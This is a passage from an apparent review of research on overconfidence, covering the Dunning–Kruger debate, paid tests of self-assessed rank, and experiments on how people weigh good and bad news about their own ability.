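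Kruger attributes these results to people giving too little weight to others when they compare themselves with them. Supporters of this view point to statistical analyses in which people's comparative ratings are closely related to their own performance and only loosely related to their estimates of others' performance. Moore found this pattern in his own earlier data, with weights of 0.45 for people's own performance and −0.29 for others', but he doubts that it shows people underweight others. If everyone estimated the group's average correctly, their estimates would all be the same and could not predict differences in their ratings, even if people took full account of them.

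Moore and Healy's students estimated their own score and another person's score separately. This should have kept them from forgetting the other person, but they still misjudged how they compared, which favours the explanation based on poor information. But Moore and Healy concede that their theory cannot explain why the effects are larger when people compare themselves with others on a single scale. Poor information and forgetting the other person probably both contribute. Neither requires people to want to be above average, though such a wish could still be raising their answers on hard tasks, which would otherwise be even lower.

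### The Dunning–Kruger pattern

The same reasoning bears on a well-known claim about the least skilled. Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested students on humour, grammar and logic, and asked them how they compared with others. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd, while the best students placed themselves somewhat too low. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge needed to notice this. For example, someone who doesn't know a grammar rule can't see that she has broken it.

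Critics reply that almost any group would show this pattern if its members judged themselves imprecisely and a little too kindly. Suppose everyone in a group is equally bad at self-assessment. Their guesses rise by only 0.3 of a percentile for each percentile of real performance, in line with the correlation of 0.29 that Zell and colleagues cite between self-ratings and measured ability. Suppose everyone's guesses are also shifted upward, so that the average guess is the 65th percentile.

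| Quarter of the group | Average true percentile | Average guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12.5 | 54 | +41 |
| Second | 37.5 | 61 | +24 |
| Third | 62.5 | 69 | +6 |
| Highest | 87.5 | 76 | −11 |

The lowest quarter look very unaware and the highest quarter look modest, although everyone here has equal insight. The slope is flat because of *regression to the mean*. When two measures are only loosely related, people at the extreme of one tend to be nearer the middle of the other. Regression alone would make the bottom and top quarters err by equal amounts in opposite directions, but the general upward shift in self-ratings makes the bottom's error bigger and the top's smaller.

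Luck on the test adds to the effect. A student of middling ability who guesses that she is at the 50th percentile may score at the 10th on a bad day. Her guess was right about her ability, but she appears in the data as unskilled and unaware. *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence* explains that error in measuring skill can by itself produce a negative relationship between performance and overestimation, even if skill and overconfidence are unrelated. It corrects for this error with an instrumental variable, a statistical method that uses another measure to separate skill from luck.

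Kruger and Dunning have disputed that their result is only regression to the mean. They point in part to an experiment in which training in logic helped poor performers see how badly they had done, which regression alone would not predict. Benoît and colleagues agree with the critics that the original design can't rule out unbiased reasoning, but their own results lead them to side with Kruger and Dunning. They gave 74 students a five-question practice quiz, asked them, under a payment scheme, to state their chance of finishing in the top half on a longer quiz, and then gave them that quiz. Because the practice and final scores came from different quizzes, bad luck on one did not carry over to the other.

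| Practice score | Students | Average stated chance of top half | Share who finished in top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 68% | 36% |
| 4 | 22 | 69% | 41% |
| 5 | 31 | 71% | 71% |

The other seven students scored two or less. The best students were exactly right on average, and the weaker ones expected to do just as well as the best. Benoît and colleagues take this as a sign that the weaker students were unaware of their lack of skill. But the critics' account also fits, because the stated chances hardly varied with the practice score and averaged 67% for the whole group, when unbiased answers would have averaged about 50%. The general overestimate and the regression cancelled out among the best students and added up among the rest.

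Both sides can explain why the worst performers make the largest errors in their own favour. They disagree about whether poor performers judge themselves less accurately than good performers, apart from the bias everyone shares. If they do, then on a test long enough that luck matters little, their guesses should follow their real ability less closely than good performers' guesses do. If the critics are right, guesses should follow ability about equally loosely at every level of skill.

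### Evidence that could separate bias from sound inference

To test for bias, researchers need to ask people for a probability, such as their chance of being in the top half, and check whether the answers average 50%. More surveys that count people above the median would not help, because a rank can mean several things. Checking the average is a stricter test than the limit on *x* and *q*, which uses only part of each person's belief.

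Tests that measure real performance are stricter still. Gneezy, Hoffman and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Can wishful thinking explain evidence for overconfidence?* If 35% of an unbiased group each claim at least an 80% chance of being in the top half, then at least 28% of the group (0.35 × 0.8) must both make that claim and finish there. Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias*, test a similar condition on 1,016 people who placed themselves in fifths of a group. Unbiased people who choose the top fifth as their most likely place should belong there more often than in any other fifth.

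All these tests assume that people know roughly what they are facing. If a quiz surprises everyone by being easy, each student may reasonably conclude that she probably beat the others, and the average stated chance will exceed 50% without any bias. The Amazon plants show the reverse. An obscure topic surprises everyone with its difficulty, so the average stated chance of winning a two-person contest can fall to 6%, even though one of the two must win, barring ties. Benoît and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to people with a good understanding of the quizzes. Experimenters can deal with this problem by showing participants sample questions and past scores, or by averaging over a fair mix of easy and hard tasks, as Moore and Healy's design allows.

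Gneezy and colleagues point out that researchers cannot see everything a person has learned about her own abilities, so they cannot calculate what she ought to believe unless they supply the evidence themselves. Even then, her answer might depart from Bayes' rule because she failed to consider other people or held on to an old opinion, rather than because of wishful thinking.

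## Paid tests of what people believe about their own skill

Most paid tests let people choose whether a prize depends on their own performance or on chance, so a flattering self-rating can cost them money. A student who thinks she will probably finish in the top half of a quiz should prefer that bet to a coin toss. If her real chance is below half, she will win less on average than she would have with the coin toss.

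### Entering a market on skill or on luck

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) asked whether overconfidence helps explain why so many new businesses fail. In their laboratory game, players decided at the same time whether to enter a market with room for a stated number of firms. The top-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. Players who stayed out risked nothing. If nine players entered a market with room for four, the entrants as a group earned nothing, because the top four won a total of $50 and the other five lost a total of $50.

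A random draw set the ranks in some rounds, and in others the ranks depended on players' scores on puzzles or trivia questions, which they answered only after making all their entry decisions. Camerer and Lovallo measured overconfidence as the difference in entry between the two kinds of round. Players might enter too often because they like gambling or misjudge how many others will enter, but either tendency should affect both kinds of round about equally. Only players who think they are better than the others have an extra reason to enter when skill counts.

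More players entered when skill counted, and the entrants earned less as a result. The difference was much larger among people who had volunteered knowing that their earnings would depend on skill, and these volunteers lost money on average in the skill rounds. People who are good at trivia have a reason to sign up for a trivia contest, so each volunteer was likely to face other skilled players. Camerer and Lovallo call the failure to allow for this *reference group neglect*. The volunteers may have known more trivia than most people and still overestimated their chances against one another.

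Grieco and Hogarth offer an explanation other than overconfidence. Players know their odds in the chance rounds but have to guess them in the skill rounds, and people may be drawn to uncertain odds on subjects where they feel competent. Their own experiment supported this, although it also showed reference group neglect. Entry also depends on how hard the contest is. In Moore and Cain's (2007) entry games, too many players entered contests with easy quizzes and too few entered contests with hard ones.

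### Voting for a test or a die roll

Hoelzl and Rustichini (2005), in *Overconfident*, varied the difficulty of the task and whether the money was real. They gave 134 people, mostly students, a 20-word vocabulary test. Beforehand, each group voted on whether a bonus of about $10 each would go to the better-scoring half or to those who rolled a four, five or six on a die. The majority's choice applied to the whole group. Everyone took the test and rolled the die whatever the result of the vote, so nobody could avoid the test by voting for the die.

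Some participants had an easy test and others a hard one, and some only imagined the bonus. Econlib (2005), an economics website, lists the share in each condition who voted for the test:

| | Imagined bonus | Real bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 63% | 64% |
| Hard test | 56% | 39% |

Real money made no difference on the easy test. On the hard test, it turned a small majority for the test into a minority of 39%, which Hoelzl and Rustichini interpret as underconfidence. But if the conditions were of equal size, each figure comes from only about 33 people, and 33 coin tosses would come up 39% heads or fewer about one time in seven. The gap between 64% on the easy test and 39% on the hard one is less likely to be due to chance.

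Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, compares these votes with the participants' predictions. In the paid, hard condition, people expected to score about 12% lower than their group, so a vote for the die made sense. But over 60% voted for the easy test, although no more than 47% of people in any condition predicted that they would beat the group average. Some of these voters may have expected to tie with the average. Others must have had a reason to vote for the test besides thinking they were better than the rest.

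Protte also repeated the paid, hard condition online with German speakers, who had 30 seconds for each of 20 word-analogy questions. Protte suspected that some of the original participants had voted for the die out of generosity, because everyone could win with separate die rolls, while on the test one person's bonus came at another's expense. One group therefore chose between the test and a lottery that gave each person a separate 50% chance, and the other between the test and a lottery with exactly 50 winners in 100. The type of lottery made no clear difference. The test got 74% of the votes in one group and 72% in the other, compared with 39% in the original study.

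This does not clearly refute the original result, partly because Protte's test was easier. Participants got 12.8 of 20 questions right, compared with about 7 in the original hard conditions and 16 in the easy ones. Also, one vote in a group of 100 almost never decides the outcome, so people could vote on principle with little effect on their own pay. Of those who chose the test, 26% gave as their reason that bonuses should go to the best performers, and some of them did not expect to be among the winners. Another 17% said they wanted the result to depend on them and not on luck.

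Even if voters cared only about money, 74% of them could choose the test without being biased, as long as at least half of those who chose it then scored in the top half. In Protte's study, 64% of those who voted for the test scored in the top half, counting ties at the median in their favour.

Participants' predictions were less accurate. On average, they expected to get 13.9 questions right and the group to get 13.0. This may be partly because they had just answered three sample questions without a time limit and got 76% of them right, compared with 64% on the timed test. The share who voted for the test rose with their score on the samples, from 10% of those who got none right to 83% of those who got all three. Moore and Small (2007) argue that feedback of this kind makes people misjudge their rank more, because it widens the gap between what they know about themselves and what they know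 about others.

### Liking a bet because it is on oneself

Williams and Gilovich (2008), in *Do people really believe they are above average?*, tested whether people believe their flattering ratings of their own traits. Participants estimated how they ranked against others on a personality test. They then chose between betting that they had scored at least as high as a randomly chosen participant and betting on a draw whose odds matched their estimate. For example, a woman who put herself at the 70th percentile chose between betting on herself and on a draw with a 70% chance of winning. If she had privately thought her rank was lower, she should have taken the draw. Participants bet as if they believed their estimates. They had no clear preference between the two bets, and a slight change in the odds of the draw was enough to make them switch.

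That conclusion depends on people not especially liking to bet on themselves. If the woman enjoys betting on herself, she may do so even though she thinks her chance is only 60%. In an experiment by Owens and colleagues (2014) that Protte describes, people chose whether to bet on their own performance or another person's, and 65% bet on themselves. The researchers attributed more than half of the excess over 50% to a preference for control, and estimated that people gave up as much as 15% of their expected earnings to have that control.

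Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, removed the effect of people's preference for control by having them choose between bets on their own performance in two different tasks, so that they bet on themselves either way. When participants instead chose between betting on themselves and betting on a random draw, their choices implied overconfidence of about 14 percentage points, at least 68% of which the researchers attribute to the preference for control. With the new method, 54% of participants expected to finish in the top half.

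They also found that people overstated their chances by 18% under a common payment method in which participants state a probability and then win either on their own performance or on a random draw. If Williams and Gilovich's participants overstated theirs by as much, someone who bet as though she were at the 70th percentile believed she was at about the 59th. So paid bets on oneself rule out idle boasting but may still overstate what people believe.

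### Tests that sound inference should pass

Even if people's beliefs are sincere and the results are corrected for control, they may have reasoned correctly from limited evidence. Benoît and colleagues designed two experiments to test this possibility. For the first, they recruited participants at Carnegie Mellon University with a notice headed "Test yourself", which said that earnings would depend on performance and on how people bet on it. They chose this wording because Camerer and Lovallo's volunteers had been so overconfident.

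The 129 participants saw sample questions and then made three choices, each between winning $10 for a good enough score on a 20-question logic and maths quiz and winning it by drawing a blue chip from a bag. They competed against people who had taken the quiz earlier. When the bag offered a 50% chance, 74% preferred to bet that they would finish in the top half. Unbiased people could make that choice, so the researchers also raised the odds of the draw in one bet and the required rank in another:

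| Bet on oneself | Chance offered by the bag | Share who bet on themselves | Most that unbiased people could | Share of these bettors who succeeded | Least expected of unbiased people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 60% | 64% | 83% | 55% | 60% |
| Top 30% | 50% | 52% | 60% | 33% | 50% |

Judged by their bets alone, the participants stayed within the limits, and many were unsure of themselves. Of those who preferred betting on a top-half finish to a 50% draw, 22% switched to the draw when it offered 60%. But too few of the bettors succeeded. An unbiased group would do as badly on the top-half bet about one time in six, so that shortfall could easily be bad luck. On the top-30% bet, only 22 of 67 bettors succeeded, which the researchers calculate would happen to an unbiased group less than one time in a hundred.

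A preference for control might explain some of the shortfall. If people overstate their chances by 18% when betting on themselves, they would choose a bet that they thought had a 42% chance over a draw with a 50% chance. About 28 of the 67 should then have succeeded. Chance alone would produce 22 or fewer successes about 7% of the time, so after this rough correction the evidence of bias is suggestive but no longer strong.

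Benoît and colleagues also tested whether wanting to be skilled makes people more confident. Half the participants, chosen at random, read that the quiz was an intelligence test and that intelligent people earn more, advance further at work and live longer. The others read only that it was a test of maths and logic puzzles. The first group did not bet on themselves more often, as they should have if wanting to be clever inflates confidence. They answered 16.6 questions correctly on average, against 18.0 for the others, so the message evidently affected them. Everyone may already have cared about doing well, since all of them had answered a notice inviting them to test themselves.

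In the second experiment, 74 students were paid for honest answers and gave themselves an average 67% chance of finishing in the top half. To check whether high answers were sincere, the researchers surprised students who stated 86% or more with a choice between losing $1 if they missed the top half and losing $1 with a 20% chance. Thirteen of these 15 students chose the first option, as people who meant their answers would. Yet among the 35% of students who gave themselves at least an 80% chance, only 58% finished in the top half, when at least 80% should have.

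In the second experiment, a student who overstated her chances by 30 percentage points lost less than 54 cents on average, whereas a similar misjudgement in the first experiment could cost $3. If the preference for control also inflated the 67% average by 18%, the students' actual beliefs averaged about 57%. That would leave seven points of excess confidence instead of 17.

Merkle and Weber (2011), in *True Overconfidence*, asked participants for the probability that they belonged to each tenth or quarter of the population. In an unbiased group, the answers should average 10% for each tenth.

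On average, participants placed themselves too high in several areas. According to Protte, Merkle and Weber could reject the hypothesis of sound inference in four of six areas, with mixed results in the other two. The overestimates came mostly from people with little skill, who rated themselves fairly low but performed even worse. Participants placed themselves too low on programming, a specialised skill.

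The third test, by Burks and colleagues, took place outside a university, with trainee truck drivers. The drivers took tests of numeracy and reasoning, then earned money if they correctly named the fifth of the group in which they had scored. A driver therefore did best by naming the fifth she thought most likely. Burks and colleagues compared these answers with the drivers' actual results and found patterns that unbiased people would not produce. The method is better at detecting overconfidence than at measuring its size, and Benoît and colleagues caution that a driver who exaggerated slightly lost little money.

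Clark and Friesen (2008) and Moore and Healy also ran tests that people who reason soundly should pass, and they found no general overplacement. Task difficulty probably explains much of the disagreement, since Benoît and colleagues deliberately used easy quizzes, while Moore and Healy mixed easy, medium and hard ones. The excess that Benoît and colleagues found probably doesn't come from participants being surprised by how easy the quiz was, because in the first experiment, showing half of them how earlier test-takers had scored did not change their bets.

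### How much of the survey effect survives payment

Of the experiments described here, only Hoelzl and Rustichini's randomly varied whether the money was real, so it is the most direct evidence on the effect of payment. Payment did not reduce the vote for the test when the test was easy. On the hard test, it lowered the vote by 17 points, but each condition had so few people that the difference could be due to chance. In Williams and Gilovich's work, participants' bets also matched their earlier unpaid ratings. Boasting to the researcher therefore probably explains little of the better-than-average effect on easy tasks and desirable traits, where surveys find it most often.

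The comparison with driving surveys is looser. When Koppel and colleagues let drivers answer "exactly average", 78% still claimed above-median skill, while 74% of Benoît and colleagues' participants bet on finishing in the top half. The figures are close, but the drivers were comparing themselves with the rest of their state, and the bettors had volunteered for a quiz. Nobody in these experiments bet on their driving, and a quiz gives quicker and clearer results than years on the road.

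The effect shrinks mostly when beliefs are measured better, not simply because people are paid. When people can bet on either their own performance or a random draw, about two-thirds of the excess bets on themselves may reflect a preference for control. By the most careful estimates here, the average person's stated chance of reaching the top half of an easy quiz is then perhaps 54% to 57%, where unbiased people would average 50%. Weak performers account for most of this modest overestimate in both Benoît and colleagues' work and Merkle and Weber's.

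Modest errors can still do harm if people act on them. Drobner (2025), in *The Evolution and Economic Consequences of Overconfidence*, put participants in a simulated labour market where earnings depended either on chance or on how well they performed compared with others. Participants saw what they earned and had to work out whether effort raised their earnings. Those who overrated their ability drew the wrong conclusions, which affected how hard they worked.

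On hard and unfamiliar tasks, people often underrate themselves relative to others. When real money was at stake, Hoelzl and Rustichini's participants preferred to let a die, rather than a hard vocabulary test, decide whether they won. Moore and Healy's students, who earned more for accurate predictions, expected to do worse than others on hard quizzes. Differences in what people know about themselves and others explain this pattern better than a general wish to be skilled, though such a wish could still add a little to people's confidence on every task. Only one experiment here tried to strengthen that wish directly, by telling people that the quiz measured intelligence, and this did not change how they bet.

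## How people respond to good and bad news about their ability

Students get marks back, drivers have near misses, and job applicants are accepted or rejected. As this evidence builds up, even a modest overestimate of one's own skill should shrink, unless people give bad news less weight than good news. Economists call it *asymmetric updating* when people weigh good and bad news differently in revising a belief.

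Experiments on asymmetric updating have an advantage over surveys and single bets because the experimenter measures people's beliefs beforehand and supplies the new evidence, and so can calculate how far each piece of news should change those beliefs.

### How researchers measure the weight of news

Most of these experiments use an intelligence test, because the result is *ego-relevant*, meaning that it bears on how people see their own worth or ability. The usual design has four steps:

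1. Participants take the test.
2. Each participant states the chance that she scored in the top half, under a payment scheme that rewards honest answers.
3. She receives a signal, "top half" or "bottom half", from a source that is right with a known probability, such as 75%.
4. She states her chance again, also for money. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat several times.

Under Bayes' rule, a signal that is right three times in four should multiply or divide a person's odds by three. Researchers work with the logarithm of the odds, because multiplying then becomes adding, and every signal should move the belief by the same fixed amount. If *p* is the stated probability, the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A signal that is right with probability *q* should shift them by λ = ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), which is about 1.1 when *q* is 75%. To allow for departures from the rule, researchers add three weights:

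after good news: new log-odds = δ × old log-odds + β(good) × λ

after bad news: new log-odds = δ × old log-odds − β(bad) × λ

For someone who follows Bayes' rule exactly, all three weights equal 1. If δ is below 1, the person's earlier belief drifts toward 50%. If both β weights are below 1, she reacts too little to any news, which psychologists call *conservatism*. If β(good) is larger than β(bad), she leans toward the flattering conclusion. The table gives an example for a woman who starts at 50%, keeps her earlier belief in full (δ = 1) and gets signals that are right 75% of the time. The weights of 0.4 and 0.2 are invented.

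| Signals received | Belief under Bayes' rule | Belief with weights of 0.4 (good) and 0.2 (bad) |
|---|---|---|
| One good | 75% | 61% |
| One bad | 25% | 45% |
| One of each | 50% | 55% |

The last row is the simplest test. One good and one bad signal cancel out, so her confidence should not change, but it rises by five points.

### Students who learned their results bit by bit

Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, ran this design online with 1,058 undergraduates at a large private university. The students had four minutes to answer up to 30 questions, then received four signals. The researchers explained how reliable the signals were by describing two robots, one that always told the truth and one that answered at random. Each signal was equally likely to come from either robot, so it was right 75% of the time. For payment, students named the chance of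 winning $3 that they would find as attractive as winning $3 if they had scored in the top half.

Mobius and colleagues excluded from their main analysis the quarter of students who moved their belief in the wrong direction at least once and the 13% who never changed it, leaving 656 people. The estimated weights were 0.370 for good news and 0.302 for bad news. On average, the students moved about a third as far as Bayes' rule requires, and about 15% further after good news than after bad. With everyone included, both weights were smaller (0.264 and 0.211), but the proportional gap was about the same. The students kept almost all the weight of their earlier beliefs, with a δ of 0.92, or 0.96 after a correction for imprecise answers.

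By chance, 224 of the students got two good signals and two bad ones. Their confidence should have ended where it began, but it rose by 4.8 percentage points on average. This result does not depend on the equation, so it is the clearest evidence in the experiment that people give good news more weight than bad news.

The lean toward good news is small compared with the general underreaction. Suppose a student who is in the bottom half starts at 50% and gets twelve signals in the expected proportion, three good and nine bad. Under Bayes' rule, her confidence falls to about 0.1%. With the estimated weights, it falls only to about 15%, assuming she keeps her earlier beliefs in full. If she gave both kinds of news the same weight of 0.336, the average of the two estimates, she would still be at about 10%, so most of her undeserved confidence comes from reacting too little to both good and bad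 news.

Good students get more good signals than weak students. If they also reacted more strongly to every signal, good news would seem to carry more weight even if wishes played no part. Mobius and colleagues compared the top and bottom halves of the class and found no real difference in how much weight they gave to signals. They also take this as evidence against simple confusion as the explanation, since the better scorers should have made fewer reasoning errors.

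A month later, the researchers invited some of the students back to do the same exercise about a robot's score. The robot's chance of being in the top half started close to the student's own confidence after the test. If the students' errors came from weak arithmetic, they should have made the same errors about the robot. The table gives the estimated weights for people who saw the same sequence of signals both times. Each person supplied eight belief changes, so the number of people is the number of belief changes divided by eight.

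| Who is included | People | Own score: good / bad news | Robot's score: good / bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed belief at least once, never in the wrong direction | 20 | 0.43 / 0.33 | 0.79 / 0.69 |
| Also those who never changed their belief | 31 | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.58 / 0.48 |
| Everyone | 60 | 0.25 / 0.16 | 0.31 / 0.16 |

In the first two rows, people reacted much more strongly to news about the robot than to news about themselves, so some of their underreaction seems to come from having their own ability at stake. The table is much weaker evidence that ego causes the lean toward good news. The gap between the weights on good and bad news is about 0.1 for the robot as well, and when everyone is included it is larger for the robot than for the students themselves. The journal version of *Managing Self-Confidence* (2022) reports that both biases are much weaker in a control experiment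 without ego, but in the 2011 figures only the drop in underreaction was statistically significant.

The payment method could also make people appear to give good news more weight than bad news. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli found that people overstate their chances by 18% under this method. A student who follows Bayes' rule perfectly but always reports 1.18 times what she believes would say 59% when she believes 50%, 88.5% after one good signal and 29.5% after one bad one. Putting her answers into the equation would give an estimated weight of about 1.5 for good news and 1.1 for bad news, although she gives both the same weight. It is unknown whether people inflate every answer in the same proportion, so this may not be what happened.

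In *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, Eil and Rao (2011) studied people's beliefs about their own intelligence and looks. After good news, people revised their beliefs in a way that was close to Bayes' rule. After bad news, their revisions were much less predictable and depended little on the strength of the evidence. In a neutral control task, the direction of the news made no difference. Eil and Rao measured how predictable the responses were and how sensitive they were to the strength of the news, so their results do not translate into weights like 0.370 and 0.302. Mobius and colleagues nevertheless consider the two sets of findings broadly consistent.

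### Paying not to know

After the last signal, Mobius and colleagues let students bid for $2 alone, for $2 plus a private email with their result, and for $2 plus a result that every other participant could also see. The difference between the first two bids measures how much students valued the private information. On average, they valued learning which half they were in at 16.5 cents and learning their exact rank at 40 cents.

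About 9% bid less for the $2 with feedback than for the $2 without it, so they were in effect willing to pay to stay ignorant. In standard economic models, nobody would do this. When others could see the result, the average bid fell by 52 cents for the top-or-bottom answer and by 71 cents for the exact rank.

Less confident students were more likely to avoid learning the truth about their ability. A student with 75% confidence was about four percentage points more likely than one with 25% confidence to value the information at zero or more. Confident students may differ from others in other ways, so the researchers also used differences in confidence that came from luck in how hard a student's test version was and how many good signals the student received. This gave a slightly larger but less certain estimate. Eil and Rao also found that people who had received negative feedback did not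 want more.

Mobius and colleagues built a model that explains these habits together. A person enjoys thinking she is able, but at some point she has to decide whether to make an investment that pays off only if she is. If she gives extra weight to good news, she can stay hopeful even when she is not able. But her belief will then swing a lot, and sometimes it will be high enough to lead her into a bad investment. Reacting less to all news reduces the swings, so the best compromise between pleasure and accuracy is to favor good news while reacting less to news of either kind. In the model, people with low confidence prefer not to get a definite answer about their ability, because it would destroy the comfortable belief.

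The students' behaviour fits the direction of these predictions better than their size. The model's ideal person gives good news three times the weight of bad news when signals are right 75% of the time and very numerous. The students, who had only four signals, gave good news about 1.2 times the weight of bad news.

### The same errors about dice

Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, tested whether the errors depend on having something at stake. At New York University, 326 students judged the chances of four unlikely events. The first was scoring in the top 15% on a quiz of maths and verbal skills, though about 30% of the students judged a randomly chosen partner's score instead of their own. The second was having correctly guessed the average temperature on a past day in New York. The other two depended on rolls of virtual dice. For each event, half the students stood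 to win an extra $80 if it had happened. Everyone received three signals about whether each event had happened, and each signal had a two-in-three chance of being right.

Overall, the students gave a weight of 0.59 to signals that the event had happened and 0.79 to signals that it had not. For their own quiz scores, they therefore gave *more* weight to bad news, the opposite of what Mobius and colleagues found. The results for each event show why Coutts does not regard this as modesty:

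| Event | Weight on "it happened" | Weight on "it did not happen" |
|---|---|---|
| Own score in the top 15% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Partner's score in the top 15% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Correct guess about the temperature | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Easier dice event | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Harder dice event | 0.40 | 0.89 |

The gap was larger for both dice events, where nobody's self-image was involved, than in the first two rows, and the $80 made no difference to how people revised their beliefs. The first two rows alone therefore don't show that people are too hard on themselves.

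Coutts suggests that the mix of signals may explain part of the pattern. The events were rare, so 63% of the signals were "it did not happen", and students tended to give less weight to whichever kind of signal they saw less often. Among those who had received one "yes" and two "no" signals by the last round, the weights were 0.31 for "yes" and 0.97 for "no". Among those who had received two "yes" signals and one "no", they were 0.86 and 0.56. This tendency probably does not explain the lean toward good news that Mobius and colleagues found, because half their students were in the top half and half in the bottom, so good and bad signals were about equally common overall.

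Despite these errors, the students' final beliefs were close to correct on average. Their stated chances averaged 33.8% after the signals, compared with 32.5% under Bayes' rule. They gave too much relative weight to "no" signals, but their beliefs also drifted toward 50%, which raised most of their estimates and partly offset the first error.

Coutts found no significant difference between personal and neutral events, but the estimate is imprecise. The lean toward good news was 0.05 larger where people had a stake than where they had none, with a margin of error of around 0.15 either way, judging by the reported significance level. The whole gap that Mobius and colleagues found was 0.07. Coutts's experiment therefore shows that people can react unevenly to good and bad news even when they have no stake in the outcome, but it cannot rule out a small extra effect of wishing.

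### Good news about money and about the world

Coutts describes an experiment by Kai Barron that did not involve ability. Participants judged which of two urns a computer was drawing coloured balls from, and for some of them one urn was worth £10. They did not give too much weight to draws that pointed to the profitable urn, and on average their judgments stayed close to Bayes' rule. Together with Coutts's results using $80 prizes, this is fairly good evidence that a modest financial stake doesn't make people treat good news as more reliable.

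People may also want things to be true because they care about others. Thaler (2022), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, tested this with more than 1,500 people. In one question, participants guessed what percentage of children with a certain leukaemia survive at least five years, choosing a number that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then read a message saying that the true figure was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong, and participants estimated the chance that it came from True News.

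An unbiased person who thinks "higher" and "lower" are equally likely to be true learns nothing about the source from the message. She should trust the source equally whichever message it sends, however much she knows about leukaemia. If people trust "higher" more, they are leaning toward the answer they like. The design therefore works even when people start with different information.

Thaler used it for three kinds of news:

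- **Pleasant news about the world**, such as higher survival rates or lower infant mortality. People rated it 0.2 percentage points *less* likely to be true than unpleasant news, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points.
- **News that favoured their political party.** People rated it 5.3 points more likely to be true than news that went against their party.
- **News that they had performed better than they expected.** People rated it 8.5 points more likely to be true than news that they had done worse, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

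People who expect better things of the world did not trust pleasant news more than pessimists did, so the result near zero does not seem to come from two groups whose opposite biases cancel out. Most of the 470 other people Thaler asked for predictions thought that all three kinds of news would make people happier, but they expected bias only for politics and performance. Thaler concludes that people don't distort evidence to keep a belief just because it feels good. The belief may also have to support their view of themselves, or help them act or persuade others, as in Bénabou and Tirole's account of why beliefs are useful.

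Without relying on the log-odds equation, the 8.5-point figure supports the view that people favour good news about their ability. However, it depends on people reporting their honest best guess. A participant who modestly understated her expected score would have good reason to believe a message that she had done better than she said. Thaler paid people for accurate guesses to discourage such understatement.

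### When people expect to learn the truth

Drobner lists nine experiments by economists on how people revise beliefs about their abilities or looks. Two, by Mobius and colleagues and by Eil and Rao, found that people gave more weight to good news. Two others, by Coutts and by Seda Ertac, found that people gave more weight to bad news, and the remaining five found no clear difference in the short run. In one of those five, by Florian Zimmermann, people's beliefs leaned toward the good news later, perhaps because they had forgotten the bad feedback.

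Some of these results depend on which people the researchers include. According to Coutts, Thomas Buser and colleagues found a stronger response to good news than to bad only when they included people who had changed their belief in the wrong direction. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele found a slightly stronger response to bad news when they excluded such people and those who had not changed their belief at all.

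By contrast, 14 of the 15 psychology and neuroscience experiments that Drobner lists found that people respond more to good news than to bad. In most of them, participants estimate their risk of misfortunes such as disease, learn the average risk for similar people, and estimate again. Drobner points out that participants in these studies know they won't learn the truth during the experiment. In economists' experiments, the researcher already has the test scores, and participants may expect to hear them soon. Coutts told participants they would.

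People may be less inclined to hold a flattering belief about themselves if they will soon learn the truth, because they have little time to enjoy the belief and a reason to prepare for disappointment. Drobner tested this idea with 200 participants in Munich, who took an intelligence test in groups of four and reported their beliefs about their rank. Some were told in advance that they would learn their true rank during the experiment, and others that they never would. Those who expected never to learn their rank gave good news more weight than bad, while those who expected to learn it treated the two more evenly.

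This is evidence that a motive is at work, because the signals were of the same kind in both conditions and only the prospect of learning the truth differed. But Drobner assigned the conditions to only ten whole sessions rather than to individuals, so one or two unusual sessions could affect the comparison more. In Coutts's experiment, timing might explain why students did not favour good news about their quiz scores, but it cannot explain why they gave extra weight to "no" signals about dice.

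### When the test seems to matter more

Drobner and Goerg (2021), in *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, varied how much people cared about their result while keeping everything else the same. The 419 participants solved 15 picture puzzles and estimated their chance of being in the top half of their session. The average estimate was 55.7%, similar to the modest overestimates in the most careful betting experiments. A random half then read an article about how well intelligence tests predict income and health, and the rest read one arguing that such tests don't properly measure intelligence. Afterwards, everyone received two signals about whether they were in the top half, each right two times in three, and knew that the true result would stay secret.

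People read the articles after stating their first belief, so the articles could not have influenced it. The groups also faced the same task and the same kind of signals, so there was no need to find a fair neutral comparison. The last two columns show what the estimated weights imply for someone who starts at 50% and gets one signal. Bayes' rule gives 67% or 33%, depending on the signal.

| Article | Weight on good news | Weight on bad news | Belief after one good signal | Belief after one bad signal |
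|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence tests matter | 0.80 | 0.48 | 63% | 42% |
| Intelligence tests are not valid | 0.64 | 0.62 | 61% | 39% |

People who had read that the tests matter gave good news much more weight than bad news, while those who had read the opposite weighted the two almost equally (p = 0.025 for the difference between the groups). At the end, the first group was 4.8 percentage points more confident than the second, after adjustment for test scores, sex and starting beliefs. Because Drobner and Goerg randomly assigned the articles, this is the most direct evidence here that caring about a result causes people to favour good news about it.

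The results for people who received one good and one bad signal fit less well. Their news cancelled out, so they should show the lean toward good news clearly. If both groups started at 50%, the estimated weights imply that the first group should have ended almost five points more confident than the second. The actual difference was 0.6 points, with a margin of error of about four. The difference was large and statistically significant, at eight points, only among people who had received two good signals. Drobner and Goerg take this variation as a sign that the articles changed how people read the news and did not simply raise everyone's confidence. It could also mean that the articles mainly made people very sure of themselves after consistently good news. In the first group, 19% ended with a belief of 90% or more, compared with 11% in the second.

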